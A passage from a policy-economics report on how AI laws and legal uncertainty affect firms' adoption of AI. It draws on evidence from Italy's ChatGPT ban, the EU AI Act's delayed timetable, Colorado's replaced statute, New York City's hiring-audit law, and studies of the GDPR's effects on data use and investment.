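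The ban therefore reduced the use of AI, at least in one profession. This wasn't certain, because people had rushed to virtual private networks. The lack of an overall effect on programmers' output therefore can't be taken to mean that the ban had no effect on AI use.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed companies during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The loss was larger for smaller companies.

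Losing ChatGPT for four weeks can't plausibly have cost that much. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, a whole month's profit is

1 / (15 × 12) ≈ 0.6%

of its value. Investors must have expected the ban to last far longer or to spread to other AI tools, unless something else hurt these companies in the same weeks. If they feared further bans, part of the 9% reflects doubt about what the authorities would do next, and only part reflects the ban itself.

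Italy's ban on ChatGPT is thus a poor example of a strict but clear rule. Everyone knew that ChatGPT was blocked, but the authority had applied a general privacy law to a new product without warning, so a firm using a similar chatbot couldn't know whether that one would be blocked next. Because the ban increased both strictness and uncertainty, the studies can't separate the effects of the two. A ban that a legislature announced a year ahead, with a precise list of forbidden uses, might have had quite different effects.

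### Uncertainty about rules, or about AI?

Reyes (2026) takes a different approach and measures uncertainty about AI in the United States directly, using an index based on newspaper coverage. The underlying paper, *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026), separates increases in uncertainty from good or bad news about AI. After uncertainty rises, share prices, wages and hours worked fall, while employment and industrial production stay close to their previous path.

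This doesn't prove that unclear AI laws damage the economy, because the index covers uncertainty about the technology, not about government policy. According to *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, an explanation from ESCoE, the British statistics research centre that published the paper, the uncertainty concerns how fast AI will advance, which jobs it will affect and how firms will adapt. Even a perfectly clear statute would leave an employer unsure whether next year's model will make this year's purchase obsolete.

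The index is only weakly correlated with existing measures of economic uncertainty, which means that a firm may postpone an AI project for reasons that neither the law nor the state of the economy explains. A survey question about "uncertainty" would not separate these reasons from legal and economic ones.

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of rules. Shen searched transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors to measure how much attention managers and analysts gave to AI, then related this to share prices. AI has two opposite effects on the returns investors expect. New opportunities lower expected returns by making companies resemble growth firms, while uncertainty about regulation raises them by exposing companies to more political risk.

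When investors expect a higher return, the company's cost of capital is higher. Suppose an AI system costs 100 and will bring in 10.5 a year indefinitely. It is worth buying if investors demand 10% a year, but not if doubt about future rules leads them to demand 11%. Legal uncertainty could therefore prevent an investment even if the firm doesn't want to wait for clearer rules.

The opportunities lower the cost of capital, so the net effect could still be in either direction. Shen's measure also counts talk about AI, and the study is about share returns, so it doesn't show that any company cancelled a project. It applies to listed companies, but most of the firms that could still adopt AI are small and get their money from a bank or the owner's savings.

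### Laws that start on different dates

American states offer a better experiment than any of these because they pass different AI laws at different times under one federal system. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this variation to study whether state laws change candidates' use of AI-generated material. It compares candidates before and after their state's law took effect with candidates in other states in the same years. Because some laws took effect partway through a year, it counts a candidate as regulated only if the election came after the law took effect.

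Businesses are harder to study this way than campaigns for governor, which take place in one state and produce public material. A national employer may use the same hiring software in every state, and its ranking tool isn't public. Comparable research on firms under state AI laws doesn't seem to exist yet.

The number of states also limits what these studies can show. The campaign study's margins of error account for the fact that candidates in the same state aren't independent of one another. For the same reason, data on 10,000 employers in Colorado would still be evidence about only one law. To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers would need several states that issued detailed instructions for the same duty on different dates.

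The existing designs identify these effects:

| Study | What differs between the groups | Effect it identifies | Is clarity separate from strictness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cette and colleagues | How many firms report obstacles | Link between worries and extensive adoption | No, and legal worries are mixed with ethics and privacy |
| Lee and colleagues | Which text managers read | Effect of a reminder on plans for one year | No, the texts differ in both |
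| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Access to ChatGPT | Effect of a sudden ban on coding output over four working days | No, strictness and doubt rose together |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Exposure to generative AI during the ban | Effect on companies' market value | No, for the same reason |
| Shen | Attention to AI in conference calls | Link between AI, political risk and expected returns | No, investors may fear strict rules as well as unclear ones |

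## What have the first AI laws done to adoption so far?

Of three prominent laws on AI in hiring, only New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, had its main duties in effect by early December 2026. Colorado replaced its 2024 statute before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring software until December 2027. Firms' behaviour in Colorado and Europe can therefore only show how they react to a law before they have to comply with it.

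### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the two dates that matter most to business:

| Start | What begins | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and a duty to teach staff about AI | Unchanged |
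| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes and telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
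| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms not to treat the amendment as a general pause, because the transparency duties began on time.

The process of delaying the high-risk duties added to the uncertainty that late technical standards and late national authorities had already caused. The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the amendment came into force six days before the duties were due to start. For eight months, firms couldn't be sure whether they had to comply by August.

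Firms that prepared on time lost money by doing so. Suppose preparation cost €100,000 and a firm finished in August 2026, 16 months earlier than it turned out to need. At an interest rate of 10%, spending the money early cost

100,000 × (1 − 1/1.1^(16/12)) ≈ €12,000.

A competitor that ignored the deadline saved that sum, and it may also get standards and templates that the first firm lacked. Firms that noticed this have a reason to start late again in 2027.

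### What a study could measure before December 2027

Any effect of the AI Act that researchers measure before December 2027 must come from the parts already in force, from uncertainty, or from firms anticipating later duties.

The parts of the EU AI Act in force impose few duties on most deployers. For a firm whose staff use a chatbot, the main duty was to ensure they had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI, and an amendment has weakened it. Firms must now "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. Neither change is likely to have much effect on adoption.

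Expecting a law can speed or slow adoption before it takes effect. An employer that expects expensive duties may decide not to buy hiring software now. But providers have a reason to launch early, because the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A provider that launches a high-risk system in January 2028, after the deadline, must meet all the new requirements. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of an identical system before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting them.

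The exemption might lead vendors to rush out launches in late 2027 and then avoid improving their products for a while. A researcher who stopped counting launches in December 2027 could mistake the rush for confidence in clear rules. But the exemption may matter little for AI software, because vendors update it so often. That depends largely on whether retraining a ranking model on new data counts as a significant change.

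### Are firms ready, and do they know which rules apply?

There is little direct evidence on readiness. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, most of them in Germany, and surveyed 15 practitioners in early 2026. The practitioners worked in areas such as data science, software development and compliance. They considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to record its obligations, tell project teams about changes in the law, or keep evidence that a system met the requirements.

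Each of the 15 respondents makes up almost 7% of the sample, so the survey can't show what share of European firms is unprepared. It was also open while the postponement was going through Parliament, so organisations that had done little by then may have been careless or may have correctly judged that the deadline would move. Lai and colleagues also describe an earlier study, based on interviews with 23 organisations, in which start-ups and smaller firms in particular struggled with tight deadlines, high costs and overlapping rules. These complaints are mostly about strictness and timing, though overlapping rules can also make the law unclear.

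To prepare, a firm must also know whether its system is high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants usually is, because the Act lists hiring. A provider may still conclude that its system poses no significant risk. It must then write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database, and the authorities may ask to see the assessment. This lets the provider decide quickly, but an employer that buys the product is relying on a judgment that an authority could later reject.

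Makers of physical products had a harder problem. Whether the AI in a lift or a medical device is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component", and the EU's legislators admitted in the amendment that the original definition, by then almost two years old, wasn't clear enough for providers to tell. The new definition is based on the AI's purpose. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that only saves electricity doesn't. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, however, that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, so the lift maker has to work out whether a fault in the energy-saving software could injure someone.

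The new definition is narrower as well as clearer, since legislators said they worried that the old one would classify too many systems as high-risk. If lift makers now adopt more AI, some will do so because they understand the rule and others because it no longer applies to them.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after selling them, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. If the Commission takes all of that time, providers of hiring software will have three months to use the template before the high-risk duties start. The postponement gave firms a fixed date, but whether they will know what to do by then depends on standards bodies and officials who have already missed one deadline.

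### Products that reached Europe late

In the best-known cases of American AI products arriving late in the EU, the obstacle was a law other than the AI Act, though people who think the Act harms adoption often cite such delays. Google held back its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions about privacy. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, when the same authority asked it to delay training its models on users' posts. Apple announced that month that it would withhold its new AI features from EU customers, and blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open their systems to rivals.

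The dates are also evidence against the AI Act as the cause of the delays. Bard reached the EU in July 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. The Meta and Apple products arrived in the spring of 2025, just after the Act's first duties had begun. If fear of the Act had kept those products out, the companies probably would not have launched them then.

These cases show that European law can delay AI products, and Apple said the problem was unclear law. The delays probably had little effect on business adoption, because firms could use competing products in the meantime. A company that wanted an assistant in 2024 could subscribe to ChatGPT, and Eurostat would still have counted it as an adopter.

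### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 AI statute did not take effect on either of its two planned start dates. StateScoop, a news site covering state government technology, reports that it was originally due to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 in an August 2025 special session, to leave time for revisions. In March 2026, a working group set up by the governor proposed a substantially different law, but in late April, with the legislative session about to end, nobody had introduced a bill.

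By then the law was also being challenged in court. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing among other things that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to make their models' output fit views the state preferred. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month, objecting that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

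The state's attorney general, who would have had to enforce the statute, then joined xAI and the federal government in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order that followed on 27 April protected firms from penalties for anything they did until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's motion to block the law. The statute still existed, but xAI hadn't yet filed that motion, so employers couldn't know when their conduct could start to incur penalties.

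According to the Colorado General Assembly's records, senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Majorities of that size make another repeal less likely, but xAI's suit was still pending in May and could delay the new law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected on 20 November that the law would begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

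### Is Colorado's new law clearer?

The replacement is clearer about which software it covers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply when a system's output is more than a minor factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, home or similar opportunity, and affects the result. The statute lists ranking and scoring as examples, so an employer that uses software to rank applicants can be confident it is covered. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises applications for a human reader, provided it produces no score or recommendation that influences the decision. It also does not cover a spreadsheet that uses no machine learning and that a person has to analyse.

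The duties themselves are less clear. A rejected applicant can request human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision and "not default to the system output". If reviewers agree with the software 95% of the time, the employer can't tell from the statute whether they are defaulting to it or the software is usually right. The attorney general's rules must also clarify the review requirements, but they aren't due until the day the duties begin.

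The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October. The draft kept the start date, and a covering letter assured firms only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, that the letter neither defined such violations nor bound the attorney general, so businesses had nothing concrete to plan around.

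The Chamber has an interest in weaker rules, but it is right on this point. An employer that makes an honest mistake in January will probably escape punishment, but it can't know that in advance. Writing the leniency into the rules, as the Chamber suggests, would reassure firms more. The statute already gives some of this protection by allowing 60 days to correct violations.

The Chamber also made requests that would not make the law clearer. It wanted the obligations to start at least a year after the final rules, and a narrower test for when software influences a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained about the short time for compliance and possible conflicts with existing laws. Firms that mainly wanted to know their duties would press for early final rules, so requests for another year suggest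 that the cost of complying matters to them as well, although a firm can't prepare properly until it has read the final text.

### What did Colorado employers do meanwhile?

Nobody seems to have measured whether Colorado employers bought less hiring software while they waited for the 2024 statute to take effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry had worried that the statute would make companies avoid the state. Those were predictions by people lobbying against the statute, and nobody can now test them directly because it was repealed.

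The episode could still be useful to researchers. From 2024 to 2026, employers in Colorado faced a strict law that never took effect, while employers in some neighbouring states faced nothing similar. If use of AI in hiring grew more slowly in Colorado, the cause would have to be anticipation of the law, including any early preparation, or doubt about whether and when its duties would arrive, because employers had no duties in force to comply with.

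The timing of purchases alone wouldn't separate those causes. If employers were waiting for the matter to be settled, purchases should have picked up after 14 May, when the milder replacement became law. But they should also have picked up if employers feared the strict duties, because the replacement dropped many of them. The period just after the attorney general publishes the final rules will be a better test of whether clarity affects adoption, if those rules explain the duties without easing them.

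### New York City's missing audits

Local Law 144 has been in operation for longer, but it also had a slow start. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The department did not finish its detailed rules until April of that year. The law requires employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants to commission a yearly audit comparing how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

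Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published an audit or a notice. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers verified what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

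The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some will never have heard of the law. The students could also have missed a document, or a notice that the employer sends only to applicants. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that a firm complies but can't establish that it doesn't.

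The sample also leans towards large, professional employers, because the researchers drew it mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates and from leading providers of internships. These employers are probably more likely than a restaurant to use screening software and to have lawyers who know the rules, so it is more surprising that only 18 audits turned up.

### How employers stayed outside the law

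The city's definition of the tools explains much of the low number. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that interviews the 20 applicants its ranking software scores highest therefore needs an audit. An employer using the same software doesn't need one if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one consideration among several.

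The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. Many employers seem to have taken this view. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

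The law is much more precise about what an audit must contain than about who needs one. Still, a lawyer can tell an employer fairly exactly how to stay outside the law, which is by keeping a person in charge and not letting the score dominate. For a firm that follows this advice, the law has removed some doubt and added almost no cost, and the firm can keep using the software. An outsider who sees no audit can't tell this firm from one that stopped using the software.

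One of the 26 employers that replied did report cutting back. To comply with the law, it keeps automated tools out of hiring for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. That is a loss of adoption caused by an AI law. Even if the 26 employers had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share of employers cutting back could be anywhere between almost zero and about 20%.

### When an audit creates legal risk

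Publishing a bad audit result can give people evidence to sue an employer for discrimination under other laws. American discrimination law uses a rule of thumb that compares the success rates of different groups. If software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70, and a ratio below 0.80 can prompt an investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum, and complying with it does not protect them against discrimination claims.

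The published results are consistent with employers withholding bad ones. Of 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. In a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The researchers note that they can't prove from the audits alone that employers withheld bad results, and employers may also have replaced or stopped using the tools that did badly.

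A clear duty under one law can thus increase a firm's legal risk under a vaguer one. Giving employers some legal protection for publishing an honest audit would remove the conflict without making the audit less demanding. The firm that avoids such tools in New York might then use them there.

### A duty with little enforcement

Employers have also run little risk of being fined for ignoring the law, because the city relied on complaints and applicants rarely know that software has ranked them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. When the state comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential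 problems in the same material.

Suppose an employer thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught in a given year, and expects a fine for 30 days if it is. The expected fine is

0.05 × 30 × $1,500 = $2,250.

If an audit costs $10,000, the employer saves money by skipping it, even without counting the risk of publishing a bad result. The audit would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeded 22%. An employer that skips the audit for this reason uses as much AI as it would without the law, so steady adoption in New York wouldn't show that firms find audit requirements easy to meet.

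Enforcement may now matter more to employers' decisions. The city department told the comptroller it would route complaints properly, train its staff, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. The text of the law stays the same, so 2026 and 2027 offer a chance to see what employers do when only enforcement changes. If many publish their first audit, that would suggest they had needed one all along and hadn't expected anyone to check. If they instead drop the software or return the final decision to recruiters, the audit requirement was a heavier burden than it seemed during three lightly enforced years.

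## What did the GDPR do to firms' use of data and technology?

Researchers have years of data on the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European technology law, which they don't yet have for the AI laws. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, from a name to an internet address, and applies to European firms and to foreign firms that serve people in the EU. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use this data. It must also record how it uses the data, keep it secure, report breaches, and honour people's requests to correct or erase it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

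Predictions of the AI Act's effects usually start with the GDPR because the two laws have a similar design. Both cover nearly every industry, set stricter requirements where the risk is higher, and leave much of the enforcement to national authorities. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, found that most studies report harm to firms. The estimated size and duration of that harm depend heavily on what researchers measured.

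### Less data in the cloud

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from one large cloud provider, which show how much data firms keep because cloud companies bill for storage. It compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, allowing for industry and earlier usage. Storage in the two groups had moved together before May 2018. Over the next year, European firms stored 13% less than comparable American firms, and in the year after that 26% less. (These are logarithmic estimates, and an exact conversion of the second gives 23%.) European firms' use of computing fell by 8% and then 15%.

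The declines are measured relative to American firms, so European firms may have kept adding data, but more slowly. Some could also have moved data to a rival provider or their own servers. But the results were similar among firms that used only this provider, and among start-ups, which rarely own servers.

Manufacturers cut their data storage most, by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. This is surprising, since software firms depend more on data. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could more easily do without the data, or found it simpler to hold less than to build systems for handling it lawfully.

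European firms behaved as though data had become 22% more expensive, with a smaller increase for large firms. But data is a minor cost for most businesses, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. These estimates leave out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary.

Consultants' surveys give much higher figures for compliance, starting at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses. That can't be typical. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, and at $1.7 million each they would have spent

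20 million × $1.7 million = $34 trillion,

which is far more than the EU produces in a year.

### Websites that dropped their suppliers

A publisher choosing an analytics service for its website is much like an employer choosing hiring software, because both buy another firm's product and take on some legal risk with it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. They loaded each homepage through a French internet connection and recorded which other companies' servers the browser contacted.

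The working-paper version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), reports that the average website had 14.5 suppliers just before enforcement began and 12.4 a week later, a drop of 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline. By December 2018 the average was back at its old level, although websites still had 6% fewer advertising suppliers.

Publishers mostly kept the largest suppliers. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them in the first week, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. A standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, and Johnson and colleagues found that the increase came entirely from Google and Facebook. Both companies also lost customers, but smaller suppliers lost proportionally more. The share of websites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% to 72%.

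Most of the recovery came from suppliers that the websites hadn't used before. Only about a third of the links that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year. Some of the recovery would probably have happened without the GDPR, because websites' use of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year. Half a year of growth at that rate would add about 0.4 suppliers per website, roughly a fifth of the recovery. The study has no control group that could measure this share, because many websites outside the EU changed their practices too.

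Suppliers of privacy compliance services, such as tools for managing consent, gained from the start, and use of these services more than doubled by December. The GDPR deterred publishers from buying some technologies and gave them a reason to buy others. Adoption figures for technology as a whole would not have shown either change.

### Investors and app developers

The largest reported losses concern new firms and products. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European start-ups made fewer deals and raised less money, particularly if they were new, worked with data or sold to consumers.

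The estimated fall in European startup investment depends on the version of the study and the measure used. AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR*, citing the published article, reports a 36% fall in investment. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, citing the 2018 working paper, reports a 17.6% fall in the number of deals and a $3.38 million fall in weekly funding from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%.

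The comparison with the United States may also exaggerate Europe's loss. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and turned to start-ups closer to home. Suppose each side of the Atlantic has 100 deals a year, and American investors move ten of theirs from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 deals and the United States 110. Difference-in-differences gives

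(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20,

which is twice what Europe lost.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. According to an NBER summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, European apps also became less intrusive.

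Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group and probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. The one-third figure is therefore better read as covering all departures, not just those the GDPR caused.

### Profits and new products

According to a widely quoted estimate, the GDPR cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% and their sales by 2%. The estimate comes from a 2022 working paper on firms in 61 countries, summarised in VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen still cited the estimate in April 2026, although the paper's published version had replaced it two years earlier.

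*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) covers 31 countries and finds that the GDPR had no significant average effect on profits or sales. Only technology firms with more exposure to European consumers did worse, with profits 2.1% lower and sales unchanged. Frey and Presidente measured exposure by the share of an industry's output that goes to those consumers. Their main sample excludes EU firms so that Europe's economic ups and downs wouldn't distort the comparison. They don't claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the lower profits.

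Smaller firms seem to have suffered more, at least judged by number of employees or assets. Firms in industries that import much of their technology from the EU also earned less, which suggests that European suppliers passed some of their costs on to customers. The same firms spent more on research and applied for more patents related to data protection. These patents may reflect the cost of complying as much as any gain from it.

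In Germany, the law seems to have changed the kind of innovation more than the amount. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used an annual survey of 6,190 firms to compare those that said data protection law had affected their innovation with similar firms that said it hadn't. At affected firms, the share of sales from products new to the firm but not to its market rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that such products averaged only about 2% of these firms' sales. Innovation as a whole didn't change significantly.

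Blind and colleagues think the law forced firms to organize their data, which helped them improve existing products but left less money for inventing new ones. About 32% of firms reported negative effects and 4% positive ones. But the comparison relies on firms' own answers. A firm whose ambitious project had failed for technical reasons might still blame data protection, and its answer would count as evidence that the law had hurt radical innovation.

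### Strict duties or vague ones?

The GDPR is both strict and vague, and hardly any of this research tries to separate the effects of strictness from those of vagueness. Firms must build data protection into their systems "taking into account the state of the art" and the cost, but the law doesn't list which measures are enough. Enforcement was also uncertain. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked resources. Regulators imposed no fines in the website industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

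The estimated 22% rise in the cost of data doesn't separate the expense of compliance from the effects of unclear rules. Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how much less data European firms used. A firm may have held less data because encryption and record-keeping were expensive, or it may have deleted old customer files because its lawyer couldn't tell whether it was allowed to keep them. The estimate counts both responses as a higher price for data, although better guidance could have prevented the deletions.

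The GDPR's text is the same across the EU but its enforcers differ, so Demirer and colleagues compared countries with stricter and more lenient regulators. They classified the countries using a 2008 survey that asked firms how strict their own data regulator was compared with others. After two years, data storage had fallen by 27% under the stricter regulators and by 21% under the more lenient ones. The 6-point difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from a 16-point larger fall under stricter regulators to a 3-point smaller one.

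Firms with a lenient regulator reacted about three quarters as much as firms with a strict one, which suggests that most of the effect came from something both groups shared, such as the law's duties or the threat of a huge fine. But the survey used to classify regulators was ten years old by 2018 and concerned an earlier law. If it misclassified many countries, the true gap would be larger. The survey also measured only strictness, and a strict regulator can be more predictable than a lenient one. No index seems to rank Europe's data regulators by how clear they are.

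Johnson and colleagues found tentative evidence that predictable enforcement matters. Websites had fewer suppliers when more people were searching online for the GDPR, and this link was weaker where the regulator had a reputation for strictness. The researchers suggest that publishers expected lenient regulators to act mainly when the public was paying attention, and strict ones to act more consistently. They acknowledge that search volume is a poor measure of what publishers expected.

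Changes over time provide a second test. If firms were holding back until they understood the law, they should have caught up once they did. The studies disagree about whether that happened:

| What researchers measured | At first | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored by European firms, relative to American ones | 13% lower in the first year | 26% lower in the second year | Demirer and colleagues |
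| Suppliers per website | 15% lower after a week | Back to the old level by December 2018 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Profits of exposed technology firms | Lower from 2017 | No significant effect from 2019 | Frey and Presidente |

The pattern in profits is consistent with a one-off compliance cost. Firms began paying this cost before the deadline, and they reported higher non-recurring expenses but no rise in operating costs. However, the data for 2019 are more limited, so a loss that year may have gone undetected.

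Firms' data storage shows no sign of catching up. The GDPR's effect on stored data doubled in the second year, and in Demirer and colleagues' extended data it levelled off around the end of 2020 but did not reverse. This is evidence against the idea that firms were only waiting. Firms could still have been overcautious because the standard was vague, since a firm that never learns exactly what the rule allows has a reason to stay well within it permanently.

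The websites' behavior looks more like a response to uncertainty. Publishers cut suppliers at the last minute, then added new suppliers when they saw that nobody was issuing fines. They learned that they could break many of the rules without being punished, which is not the kind of clarity that advocates of clear rules have in mind. Most websites that asked for consent contacted their suppliers before the visitor had answered, even though several regulators had said this was unlawful.

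When enforcement became more credible, publishers cut back again. In autumn 2020 an industry body introduced a stricter framework for handling consent, and in spring 2021 a French deadline for complying with tracking rules expired. Johnson and colleagues found fewer suppliers and higher concentration around both dates. The law's text hadn't changed, so this is evidence that clearer enforcement can reduce the use of a technology when firms have been using it carelessly. But the French deadline also raised the chance of a fine, so even here clarity and strictness increased together.

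Websites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as websites with a mostly European audience. Johnson and colleagues point to the fines, which depend on worldwide revenue, so a mainly American publisher risked a large penalty to serve a few European readers. But these publishers also had the most reason to doubt whether the law applied to them. It covers foreign firms only if they target people in the EU, and European regulators didn't clarify what "targeting" meant until November 2018. This clarification could have been a good natural experiment on the effect of clearer rules, but the researchers' last scan took place on 3 December, probably too soon to show a response.

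The behaviour of American venture investors also points to uncertainty about the law. A start-up in Berlin has the same duties whether its investors are in Munich or California, so the cost of those duties should deter German and American investors about equally. But Jia, Jin and colleagues found that the distance between investor and start-up mattered more after the GDPR took effect, and that American investors relied more on joint deals, particularly ones led by a European investor. A local partner can't make the law less strict, but it may understand the law and the regulator better.

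Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR had a much smaller effect on venture investment after it passed in April 2016 than after it took effect in 2018. Firms' duties were already settled when the law passed, so investors who look five or ten years ahead should have reacted then. They may have learned only in 2018 how expensive compliance was, or realised how little anyone knew about enforcement. They may also have ignored the law until it made headlines, as many firms did.

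Strict duties and large fines probably explain more of the lasting fall in stored data, while doubts about enforcement probably explain more of what happened to websites and foreign investment. Nobody has a sound basis for assigning each cause a percentage of the total effect. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that the German shift away from radical innovation may also partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply. This is plausible, since it is easier to judge the legality of a product that others already sell. But the data are also consistent with Blind and colleagues' explanation that compliance used up money and staff.

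### From storing data to buying AI

The GDPR already applies to AI that uses personal data, so it is more than an analogy for AI law. An employer that uses software to rank job applications must comply with it whatever happens to the AI Act. Italy used the GDPR to ban ChatGPT. About half of the EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it worried about breaching data protection rules.

For firms that build their own AI, the cloud study is the most relevant evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that data and computing are strong complements, meaning that firms need both and can't easily substitute one for the other. A retailer that trains a model on its customers' purchases needs plenty of both, so a law that makes personal data more expensive could shrink the whole project. Frey and Presidente also mention research finding that AI start-ups with European customers were more likely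 to create a post for handling the GDPR or to divert staff to it.

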